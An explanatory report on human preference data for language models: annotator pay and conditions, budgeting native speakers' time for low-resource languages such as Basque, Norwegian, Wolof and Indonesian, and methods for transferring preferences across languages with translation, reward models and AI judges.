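Developers still buy human preferences. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people. A small contract for human preferences costs around $500,000 and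 might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Lambert adds that the other main uses of human data are now writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

This change has brought in more specialists. 凤凰网 describes a former marketing writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. The project stopped two days after Katya started and was later cancelled. Katya's next job was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, so the older kind of work still exists. Afraid of losing this job too, Katya worked until sleep became unavoidable, and such fatigue makes careful judgement harder.

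The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, but their hours may vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed much lower rates, with platform medians ranging from $37 to $180 an hour for medical and nursing work and from $20 to $141 for law. These figures come from a commercial job board and show advertised rates, not earnings. Some of the gap arises because platforms recruit in different countries. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the work as precarious even for the best-paid specialists.

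Pay for general data work can be far lower. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents per task across five platforms. At the same time, a subsidiary of Scale AI was offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology and the Malay language. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder after months of annotating pornography and posing as a sex chatbot. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Much of this work involves images or moderation, so the figures don't show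 what people earn for comparing chatbot answers.

Workers have also sued Scale AI in the United States over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to traumatic material. Some said they had to discuss suicide and murder with a chatbot. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, offers mental health support and pays at least the local minimum wage. Anthropic says in its system card that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but it gives no pay rates there.

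## Collecting data from speakers of a low-resource language

A developer in English can buy more preference labels if it needs them. A project for a small language may depend on a few dozen people with a few free evenings each, so it has to choose carefully what to ask of them. They could supply ordinary text for pretraining, write prompts, write demonstrations or compare candidate answers.

### Why comparisons usually come last

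It makes sense to spend speakers' time in that order, with comparisons last, because annotators can choose only among answers the model can already write. Suppose a native speaker would accept a share *q* of the model's answers as fluent, and the model writes two independent answers to a prompt. The chance that neither is fluent is (1 − *q*)², and the chance that exactly one is fluent is 2*q*(1 − *q*).

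| Share of fluent answers | Neither fluent | One fluent | Both fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

When neither answer is fluent, an annotator can still pick the less clumsy one, but the label contains no example of good writing. If only 1% of a model's answers are fluent, annotators would need about 50 comparisons to see a single fluent answer. At 20%, nearly a third of the pairs would contain one fluent and one unfluent answer, and reinforcement learning could make fluent answers more common. Fluency is a matter of degree, so there is no exact point at which comparisons become useful, but they are a slow way to teach a language.

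Demonstrations contain good writing, but not much of it. Three thousand answers of 200 words each come to 600,000 words. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) used about 600 million words of Basque to continue pretraining an existing model, which raised its score for understanding Basque by over 12 points. Only ordinary text exists in such quantities, because people have already written it for other reasons.

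Prompts are collected before demonstrations because they are quick to write and both SFT and RLHF need them. Prompts written by speakers of the language also show what those speakers want to ask, unlike prompts translated from English.

### When the model is already fluent

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tried a different order with Norwegian. The language has about 5 million speakers and had no large set of hand-written demonstrations, but one model, NorMistral 11B, had been pretrained extensively on Norwegian text. The researchers first trained this model on LIMA's 1,000 English demonstrations to teach it to answer prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on translated prompts. The model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each prompt, and an AI judge, given an English reference answer, scored them. The only Norwegian answers the model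 trained on were therefore its own. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of NorMistral on machine-translated demonstrations.

Five native speakers then compared the fluency of the answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model trained on translations, counting a tie as half a win. It also won 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge. Translating even the small set of LIMA demonstrations into Norwegian, instead of leaving them in English, lowered the final model's score on an automatic fluency test from 94.2 to 91.0.

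For a fluent model, judgements of its own answers can therefore be more useful than demonstrations, at least if the demonstrations are translations. The experiment did not include demonstrations by native writers, and the annotators rated only fluency. The training also used no preferences from Norwegian speakers, so we don't know whether they would have worked better than the AI judge's scores.

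*SAGA* (2026) argues that preference data, not model capacity, is the main bottleneck for low-resource languages. This is plausible for the languages it tested, Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, because models already write them fairly well. The method takes its preferences from a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and improved the models' grammar in all three languages without human labels. If a language has a good parser, its speakers can spend their time on faults that the parser can't detect.

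Wolof, which has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal, is harder to collect text for than Basque. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange could collect only 13 million tokens of plain Wolof text for *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). This was less than a 250th of the Basque collection that Sainz and colleagues used, and too little for continued pretraining. The Orange researchers instead trained Qwen3 models on 446,000 examples, most of them machine translations into Wolof or pairs of French and Wolof sentences. The original models scored close to chance on Wolof tasks, and the trained ones did far better.

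Demonstrations can therefore make up for some missing text, but only if there are far more of them than a crowd could realistically write. At 20 minutes each, the 215,000 translated examples of general tasks would have taken people about 72,000 hours to write. Orange could produce them with Google Translate because it already handled Wolof well. For a language without usable machine translation, finding more text is still the most promising first step.

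### A budget of 1,000 hours

How far would 1,000 hours of native speakers' time go? The table uses illustrative rates.

| Task | Assumed pace per hour | Result of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new text | 500 words | 500,000 words |
| Correcting scanned text | 6,000 words | 6 million words |
| Writing prompts | 20 | 20,000 prompts |
| Writing and checking demonstrations | 3 | 3,000 demonstrations |
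| Comparing two answers | 15 | 15,000 preference labels |

Only the comparison rate is based on a measurement. Samuel and colleagues' annotators each took 15–20 hours to compare 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. They judged only fluency, but the answers were long. The other rates are guesses, which a project team should replace with timings from its own pilot.

A crowd can't type a pretraining corpus. Even six million words of corrected scans would be 1% of the Basque text that Corral and colleagues used. A few hours spent persuading a newspaper or publisher to share its archive could bring in more text than the crowd could produce with the whole budget. Text is the most important data to collect, but collecting it doesn't have to take the most hours if an archive is already digital.

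Here is one way to divide the time, depending on how well the model writes the language.

| Task | Model not yet fluent | Fluent model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and correcting text | 500 hours: up to 3 million words, plus any archives | none |
| Writing prompts | 100 hours: 2,000 | 150 hours: 3,000 |
| Writing demonstrations | 300 hours: 900 | 100 hours: 300 |
| Comparisons for training | none | 650 hours: 9,750 |
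| Comparisons for testing | 100 hours: 1,500 | 100 hours: 1,500 |

With a fluent model, the project can collect about three training comparisons for each prompt. It should save some of them for a second batch, collected after the first round of reinforcement learning has changed the model's answers. The 300 demonstrations are for kinds of answer that the model never produces, such as a formal letter in the local style. The organisers could find out which column applies by showing speakers two answers to each of 100 prompts, which would take about seven hours. If speakers reject most of the answers as unfluent, the project needs more text.

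Any such budget has a weakness, because volunteers' hours aren't interchangeable. At four minutes each, the 12,890 comparisons in the Basque arena come to about 860 hours of work, but only half an hour per participant. Few of those people would have agreed to correct scans instead.

### What a Basque chat model needed

Sainz and colleagues studied which ingredients matter most for a Basque chat model. They used three starting models: the Llama 3.1 base model, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. To each they could add Basque text, English demonstrations, Basque demonstrations, any combination of these, or nothing, which gives 24 possibilities. They excluded those that would repeat a model's earlier training, leaving 18 configurations, including Llama 3.1 Instruct without any changes. All 18 had 8 billion parameters.

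No Basque speaker had to write training demonstrations. Llama 3.1 Instruct generated 4 million English prompts and answers, but the researchers trained on only about a million because this worked better overall. They had the Basque base model translate English demonstrations into Basque. The translations were generally good but sometimes changed the task. For instance, a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

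The researchers tested the results on Basque benchmarks and in an arena where Basque speakers compared answers. The table shows half of the configurations.

| Starting model | Basque text added | Demonstrations added | Benchmark accuracy | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | no | none | 51.8% | 722 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | no | Basque | 56.8% | 918 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | yes | none | 62.7% | 942 |
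| Llama 3.1 Instruct | yes | English | 64.2% | 1,038 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | yes | Basque | 63.7% | 1,050 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | yes | both | 64.2% | 1,050 |
| Llama 3.1 base | no | both | 54.3% | 915 |
| Llama 3.1 base | yes | both | 61.2% | 1,025 |
| Basque base model | no (already trained on it) | both | 61.0% | 1,008 |

Basque text made the largest difference. Adding Basque text and English demonstrations raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's accuracy by 12 points and its arena score by 316. On the usual chess scale, a 316-point lead means winning about 86% of comparisons, though the formula printed in the paper gives 69%. The text alone accounts for 220 of the 316 points. The English demonstrations added the other 96, apparently by preserving the model's ability to follow instructions while it learned Basque.

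Training on Basque text also improved the model's answers about the Basque Country. Llama 3.1 Instruct originally answered 45.0% of questions about local culture correctly. Training on Basque text alone raised this to 66.3%, while training on Basque demonstrations alone lowered it to 43.0%. The demonstrations were translated from the output of an English-centred model, so they probably contained little local knowledge.

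After training on the same text and demonstrations, the chat model Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 21 to 65 arena points higher than the Llama base model. Teaching Basque in a separate stage before the demonstrations had no clear advantage over doing both at once. These results go against the usual practice of teaching a base model the language first and instruction-following afterwards.

The benefit of the Basque demonstrations is less clear. Once the chat model had been trained on Basque text and English demonstrations, adding Basque ones raised its arena score by only 12 points, which is within the margin of error. When training started from either base model and included Basque text, replacing English demonstrations with Basque ones lowered the language-quality score by 23 to 32 points. Translationese is a likely reason, given the similar result in Norwegian. Demonstrations by native writers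 might work better, and Sainz and colleagues plan to try them.

After training on Basque text and English demonstrations, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored about three points lower on English benchmarks and four points lower on Spanish ones. Most Basque speakers in Spain also use Spanish, so they could notice the difference. A version with 70 billion parameters scored 1,141 in the arena, compared with 1,153 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,188 for GPT-4o, two leading commercial models of 2024.

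The study strongly supports putting text first for a language with billions of available tokens. The researchers warn that their conclusions may not hold for languages with far fewer, and Lecorvé and colleagues' work with Wolof suggests they are right.

### The Basque arena

The arena was open for 14 days to any Basque speaker aged 14 or over, whatever their proficiency. Participants reported their education and proficiency in Basque, then wrote a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and chose between them. About 1,680 people contributed 12,890 preferences, most of them from participants with a university degree and high or native proficiency.

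The 21 chatbots (18 small models, one large model and two commercial ones) formed 210 possible pairs, so each pair was compared about 61 times on average. This is too few to measure most pairs precisely, but the Bradley-Terry model combines results across all of them. In the global ranking, most of the 90% confidence intervals extended 10 to 17 points either way.

To attract people, the organisers gave participants raffle numbers according to how active they were. This increased participation but also drew dishonest users, who submitted as many judgements as they could without caring about quality. The organisers banned these users using automatic rules and manual review. They had also warned participants that they would check control answers and exclude from the raffle anyone who failed. Limiting the raffle numbers per person would have weakened the incentive to rush, but might also have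 reduced the number of judgements from honest enthusiasts.

Sainz and colleagues used the preferences to evaluate their models, not to train them. They wrote that adding preference training would have doubled the work again. They released the data for others to train on, but nobody seems to have published a model trained on it. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the study's Basque models as AI judges, but apparently on translated data.

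The preferences could still be useful for training because real users wrote the prompts. But many of the comparisons involve weak models, so a developer would probably also want new comparisons of its own model's answers.

The arena may also reduce the need for future arenas. Across the models, average accuracy on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation of over 0.80 with the arena scores, and the tests that people originally wrote in Basque were among the best predictors. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. A small community could therefore write one good exam in its own language, use it to reject weak models, and ask its speakers to compare only the most promising ones.

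### Judging language and content separately

Participants in the Basque arena voted twice on each pair of answers, once for content and once for the quality of the Basque, and could call a tie on either. If the two votes conflicted, they also said which answer was better overall. English arenas rarely need a separate vote on language because nearly every chatbot writes fluent English. In Basque, some answers are correct but badly written and others are well written but wrong, so a single vote wouldn't show a developer why a participant rejected an answer.

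In the two votes, the 70-billion-parameter model trailed GPT-4o mainly on content. It scored 1,127 for content against GPT-4o's 1,183, while its language score of 1,083 was within the margin of error of GPT-4o's 1,093. More work on its grammar would therefore have done little to close the gap. Some smaller models were also weaker on content than on language, including one that ranked eighth for language and thirteenth for content.

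Lecorvé and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wolof. Twelve speakers compared five models for correctness, formatting, language quality and overall preference. The 8-billion-parameter Wolof model scored 1,058 for language quality, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1,066, but trailed it on correctness, with 1,035 to Gemini's 1,104.

A model's poor command of a language can also make it look safer than it is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) uses training data made up of 10,000 prompts translated into Hausa, a major West African language, with human corrections for 3,000 of them. Before any Hausa training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed very safe because it refused so many harmful requests, but almost all its refusals were poorly written. The model could barely write Hausa, so it had little chance of giving harmful instructions. In a Basque test with only 50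 harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 Instruct gave unsafe answers to 8% before additional training and 24% afterwards. The researchers attributed the lower figure to the model's failure to understand the requests.

Fluency isn't always easy to judge, even for native speakers. When Samuel and colleagues' annotators expressed a preference, they matched the majority verdict 83.2% of the time. The researchers also built an automatic scorer from existing material, pairing language learners' sentences with corrected versions, and original Norwegian sentences with versions machine-translated into English and back. The scorer agreed with the annotators' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases. It can't fully replace native speakers, whose votes the researchers needed to check whether it worked, but it can test many more answers than they have time to read.

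A fluent answer can still sound foreign. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) therefore asked for separate ratings of fluency, general tone, tone suited to the place, and knowledge of local facts. Their example for local tone is a guest at a family gathering who wants to ask politely for a second helping. The answers averaged 4.01 out of 5 for fluency and 3.48 for general tone. But they tested each quality with different prompts, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

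### IndoPref and other collections

Indonesian has many speakers and models write it fairly well, so asking speakers to compare model answers is a sensible use of their time. For IndoPref, Wiyono and colleagues collected five model-written answers to each of 522 prompts. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and adapted others, including maths and coding problems, from teaching materials and websites. Two separate groups of native speakers then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency, and picked the best answer overall.

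Five answers per prompt make ten pairs, so 522 prompts could have produced 5,220 comparisons. The dataset has 4,099, probably because the other pairs were tied. The two groups' ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But these figures measure agreement on ratings of single answers, and people easily agree that a good answer deserves a 5 and a bad one a 1. They don't measure how often two people would choose the same answer from a pair that both deserve a 4.

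The researchers also acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow part of the population. High agreement within such a group may partly reflect shared background. Because Indonesia is so varied, recruiting a larger second group from other regions would be more useful than collecting more ratings from the same people. The maths and coding prompts are a doubtful use of scarce annotators, since a program could check many of the answers.

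The best-known precedent for crowd-written demonstrations is Aya, a project in which volunteers wrote and edited prompts and answers in dozens of languages. Its 2024 dataset includes a few thousand examples in Wolof. Lecorvé and colleagues kept these out of their training data and used Aya as a source of tests, including 865 questions about culture and 244 spelling-correction exercises. A few thousand examples would have made little difference among 446,000 training examples, but native Wolof writing was too scarce to waste on tests.

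Several larger collections of human preferences include languages other than English, but they mostly cover widely spoken ones. MENLO has 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety. Its prompts began as English templates, which translators adapted to each place. At least three native speakers from the right region rated each pair. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an AI judge on the ratings, then used it as a reward model. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which had over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French. Unlike the two-week Basque event, the arena is a permanent public service, and its developers offer the software for reuse in other languages.

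Human preference data in African and Indian languages is much harder to find. The Hausa safety dataset adapts existing English data, so Hausa speakers mainly corrected translations. The Wolof comparisons tested finished models. Community Alignment includes Hindi, and an earlier collection, Pariksha, had 200 prompts across ten Indian languages. However, *Relic* lists Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia among the Indian languages with little good preference data. None of these collections covers an Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, though smaller or less publicised collections may.

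### Dialect, spelling and script

Someone has to decide what counts as correct before annotators can judge language quality. The organisers of the Basque arena instructed every chatbot to answer in formal standard Basque. For *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a grammar test for language models, three fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs of sentences following the official standard for Irish, which excludes features particular to dialects. A standard makes judgements more consistent, and schools and public offices often use it. But the model may then treat dialect speakers' ordinary writing as a mistake.

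RLHF can further reduce a model's use of dialect. If most annotators prefer the standard form, the policy may stop using dialect almost entirely, much as it would drop religious replies that only a minority wanted. A project can reduce this risk by recording each annotator's dialect and asking speakers to judge answers in their own variety. Whitehouse and colleagues treated regional varieties of languages such as Spanish and Portuguese separately for this reason.

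Pretraining on the standard language may already help with dialects. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) tested models on short stories about everyday physical events. In Western Basque, the 70-billion-parameter Basque model did better than the others on every measure. In standard Basque, ordinary Llama 3.1 was better at the simplest task, identifying which story was plausible, scoring 84.8% against the Basque model's 81.5%.

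Data collection for dialects can also build on existing material. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) lists local news sites, radio stations, tweets and dictionaries. It also describes a 5,000-item test that people adapted into dialect by hand, and another test that language models adapted and native dialect speakers then checked. Checking a model's version should take less time than writing one, but both require dialect speakers.

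Prompts and answers need different spelling rules. Users type quickly, mix languages and leave out accents, so correcting their prompts would make the training data less realistic. For answers, the organisers should agree on which spellings are acceptable and tell annotators not to penalise any of them. Otherwise, annotators may reject a good answer because it uses a spelling from a neighbouring area.

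A language may also have more than one script. Manipuri speakers use both the Bengali script and Meetei Mayek, and annotators who read only one can't compare answers written in the other. MENLO includes romanised versions of some languages as separate varieties, since many people type in the Latin alphabet even when their language has its own script.

### Few annotators, and who decides

Crowd-work websites may have too few suitable people to hire. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in five countries to check whether their models expressed typical national values. Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so the researchers tested the models only with people in India, Brazil and Japan. They did this work in English, and it would be harder still to find people in Zimbabwe who can also judge the quality of writing in a particular local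 language.

Schools, broadcasters and cultural associations may be better places to recruit speakers, although they attract people with more education or stronger views about correct usage. The Basque arena also accepted learners and recorded their level. A developer can then count everyone's vote on content but give more weight to proficient speakers' votes on language.

When there are few contributors, one enthusiast can dominate the dataset, as happened to some extent even among OpenAssistant's thousands of volunteers. If contributor *i* supplies a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the labels, a common measure of how many people the data effectively represents is

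$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If one of 100 contributors supplies 30% of the labels and the others share the rest equally, dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives 10.5, so the data is about as diverse as if 10 or 11 people had contributed equally. OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts for InstructGPT, but a small project may not want to discard work. It can keep every label and give less weight to those from its most active contributors, or ask those contributors to switch to other tasks, such as checking demonstrations.

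A small community also makes anonymity difficult. If a language has a few thousand speakers, neighbours may recognise a person from their dialect, age and choice of topics. Organisers can leave some of these details out of the published preference data, but then other researchers can't use them to study dialects or reweight the labels.

Communities may also want a say in what happens to the data. *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024), a brief from the language-access non-profit CLEAR Global, recommends telling people how their language data will be used, involving them in decisions about its applications, and identifying where language technology is not appropriate or wanted.

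The Basque organisers told participants that the data would be used to evaluate models and develop new ones, and promised to delete their email addresses afterwards. They said they would also publish the prompts, answers and preferences under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. Open release makes large companies more likely to improve their models' Basque, since they can use the data without asking permission. But speakers who later object to a use have no practical way to withdraw their contributions.

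Whoever pays for the work can also influence which uses come first. Orange's employees annotated the Wolof data, and 13 of the 63 tests came from the company's own material, mainly for customer service. Lecorvé and colleagues acknowledge that their models may displace customer service workers, and recommend leaving complex cases to human staff. Wolof speakers may welcome a telephone company that understands them and still worry about those jobs. A community has the most influence over such decisions before it hands over the data, while organisers still need its help.

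## Carrying preferences over from larger languages

A project that can't recruit enough native speakers can try to reuse human judgements already made in English or another large language. It can translate existing preference pairs, use a reward model trained on other languages, use a multilingual AI judge, or train the policy in large languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer (improvement in one language from training data in another). Each of these methods assumes that something stays the same across languages.

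| Substitute | What has to stay the same | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Translated preference pairs | the better answer is still better after translation | fluency, politeness, local facts |
| Reward model from other languages | good and bad answers look as different to the model as they do in English | languages the model can barely read, including on safety |
| Multilingual AI judge | the judge understands the answers and applies the same standard | tone, natural wording, comparing scores between languages |
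| Transfer within the policy | what the policy learns doesn't depend on the language | anything particular to the language or place |

Suppose a tenant in England asks how to get a deposit back, and annotators prefer an answer that names the right official scheme and includes a friendly letter to the landlord. In an Indonesian translation, the answer is still clear and well organised, so the label still holds for those qualities, but the scheme doesn't exist in Indonesia. The translator also has to choose between the formal *Anda* and the familiar *kamu* for "you", and the letter may sound stiff even if it has no mistakes. If the rejected answer told the tenant to stop paying rent, how dangerous that advice is also depends on local law.

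### Translating preference pairs

Translation can make both answers in a pair sound unnatural without spoiling the label. If stiff wording lowers both scores equally, the difference between them doesn't change, so the label is as useful as before for everything except fluency, which a model can't learn from two unnatural answers. The label becomes unreliable when translation affects the two answers differently, for instance when it adds an error to the preferred answer or corrects the grammatical mistakes that made annotators reject the other one.

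In 2024, Corral and colleagues machine-translated 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, into Basque and trained two models on them with DPO. A Llama model that they had already adapted with Basque text and translated demonstrations went from 23% to 30% correct answers. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 6% to 2%. One native speaker judged the answers to 100 prompts, so changes of seven and four answers could be chance, but their directions fit the later finding that a Basque model needs Basque text first. Llama 3.1 Instruct answered 91 of the same prompts correctly in English, so translated preferences closed very little of the gap between Basque and English.

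Translated demonstrations are riskier because SFT trains the model to copy their wording. In the CroCo study, Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts and answers into six languages and fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on them for SFT. For DPO, they translated only the prompts. The model wrote its own answers, and a reward model picked the preferred and rejected ones. The table gives the change in the model's average benchmark score in each language, after training in English alone or in the language tested.

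| Language tested | SFT, English | SFT, translated | DPO, English | DPO, translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −1.2 | −5.3 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | −1.0 | −2.9 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | −2.7 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −4.7 | −7.6 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −1.6 | −3.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

In five of the six languages, SFT on translations did worse than SFT on the English originals. DPO did much less harm and sometimes helped. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the argument above, that translation noise spoils demonstrations but not comparisons. But the answers used for DPO weren't translations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing answers from the benefit of avoiding translated ones. Another of their results suggests that both matter. When they used SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers, the worst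 loss in these languages was 2.0 points, compared with 7.6 for translated answers, but four of the six scores still fell.

A pair can also contain one translated answer and one original, and the label may then mainly reflect which answer was translated. For *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. Cohere's Command model answered each prompt in English, and software translated its answer. A more multilingual model, Command R+, answered directly in the other language. A reward model then labelled the pairs and ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

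A rule that always rejected the translation would therefore have matched 91% of the labels without using the prompt. Dang and colleagues partly intended this, since they wanted to steer the model away from translationese. The untranslated answers also all came from the stronger multilingual model, so we can't tell how much of the 91% was due to wording. Pairs like these can teach a model to avoid clumsy translations, but they contain little information about which of two natural answers is more helpful.

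### Reward models that learned from other languages

Developers build most reward models from language models trained on text in many languages. If the model represents a helpful answer in Danish much as it represents one in English, a preference learned from English labels can carry over to Danish. The reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly.

CroCo relies on this. Its reward model was trained on English preferences but started from Qwen3-8B, which is multilingual. The policy generated 64 answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer that scored about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. Trained on seven languages together, EuroLLM-9B won between 53.8% and 58.4% of comparisons with its original version, after a correction for length. They also trained it separately for Galician,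 Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and it beat the original in all four. Its win rate against a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, rose only in Galician and Maltese.

AI models, not people, judged these answers. The main judge was a Qwen model, and the reward model was also built on Qwen, so the two may have shared some preferences. A judge from another developer, Mistral, also favoured the trained EuroLLM in all seven main languages, but by smaller margins. All the languages were European and used the Latin alphabet.

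*Relic* reports much worse results in four Indian languages. It translates a question about how to hotwire a car, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, into Hindi and Bodo. A Skywork reward model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 against −3.64. Reinforcement learning with the Bodo scores would have pushed a policy towards the unsafe answer.

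Mistakes like this were common. The researchers translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, checked the translations by hand, and tested two reward models on them. Across the 24 combinations of model, language and dataset, accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 62.5% and averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Relic* improves the scores by showing the reward model examples before it scores an answer. A search program selects up to eight examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali, each with an answer labeled good or bad. The researchers trained the program to find contrasting examples that led the reward model to score good answers high and bad ones low. Randomly chosen examples often reduced accuracy, but the trained program raised average accuracy across the 24 combinations to 65.0%.

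That is a clear improvement but still a weak signal. If the errors are random, a label with 65% accuracy provides about 0.07 bits of information, less than a fifth of what an annotator who is right 84% of the time provides. The method also needs 1,000 labelled answers in the target language. Labelling single answers as good or bad is easier than finding two suitable answers and comparing them, but speakers still have to do some work, if only to check translations. The researchers tested accuracy but did not train a policy with the improved scores.

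A different remedy uses a model's implicit reward, the shift in an answer's probability after DPO in English. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, put the English version of a prompt before an answer in another language and computed

$$r = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

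Here *x*<sub>en</sub> is the English prompt with an instruction to answer in the other language, *y* is the answer, π is the model after DPO in English and π<sub>0</sub> is the model before it. The last term penalises length. The English prompt keeps at least half of the input in the language the model learned its preferences in.

To check the scores, they had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs per language. The table shows how often each way of scoring agreed with GPT-4o.

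| What the reward model saw | English | Average of Spanish, Russian, German and French |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 71% | 65% |
| Original prompt and answer | 71% | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71% | 47% |
| Original prompt and answer, separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 65% | 62% |

Translating the answers back into English so that an English reward model could score them destroyed the signal. Yang and colleagues think the language model distorted the answers when it translated them. It may also have repaired some of them. A clumsy German sentence can become a good English one, so a project that judges answers through translation can't reliably detect bad writing.

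They then used the scores for training, with 3,000 translated prompts and ten answers to each. Two rounds of DPO raised a Llama 3 model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 13.7% to 26.4% across five languages, including English. After a correction for length, the gain was 6.0 points instead of 12.7. In a separate experiment with lower-resource languages, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures are not corrected for length, so the real gains were probably smaller. The Swahili result is consistent with the model seldom writing a good Swahili answer for the reward to select.

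### How accurate are multilingual AI judges?

AI judges score highly on M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in 22 languages besides English. Zhang and colleagues measured 90.8% average accuracy for a recent Qwen judge and 88.2% for CroCo's reward model, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the benchmark's languages counts as low-resource. The benchmark's prompts and answers are also translations from English. A judge can score well by spotting factual errors or broken code, without knowing which answer a native speaker would find natural.

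IndoPref is a harder test because its prompts came from Indonesian speakers and models wrote the answers directly in Indonesian. Wiyono and colleagues tested twelve models on it in 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human preference 74.3% of the time. Results depended on the task, as the scores for three of the models show.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
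| Creative writing | 81.8% | 76.7% | 81.5% |
| Maths | 81.0% | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 71.3% | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| Translation | 58.0% | 54.8% | 60.9% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 74.3% | 69.8% | 71.7% |

Most of the judges did worst on translation, which requires exact knowledge of both languages. The small Skywork model did almost as well as Gemini overall, although it had learned mostly from English preference pairs. Indonesian is evidently close enough to the languages these models know well that English preferences are useful for it.

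The language of the instructions can also matter. Translating the judges' instructions into Indonesian lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.5% but barely changed Gemini's. A developer who uses an AI judge for a smaller language should therefore try the instructions in English first.

An accuracy of 74% sounds mediocre, but human labels contain mistakes too. Suppose that IndoPref's labels were right 84% of the time, like the estimate for a single InstructGPT contractor, and that the judge's mistakes were independent of the annotators'. A judge who was right 90% of the time would then match only

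$$0.9\times0.84 + 0.1\times0.16 = 77\%$$

of the labels. Gemini's 74.3% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 86%. IndoPref's labels may be more reliable than that, in which case Gemini did worse.

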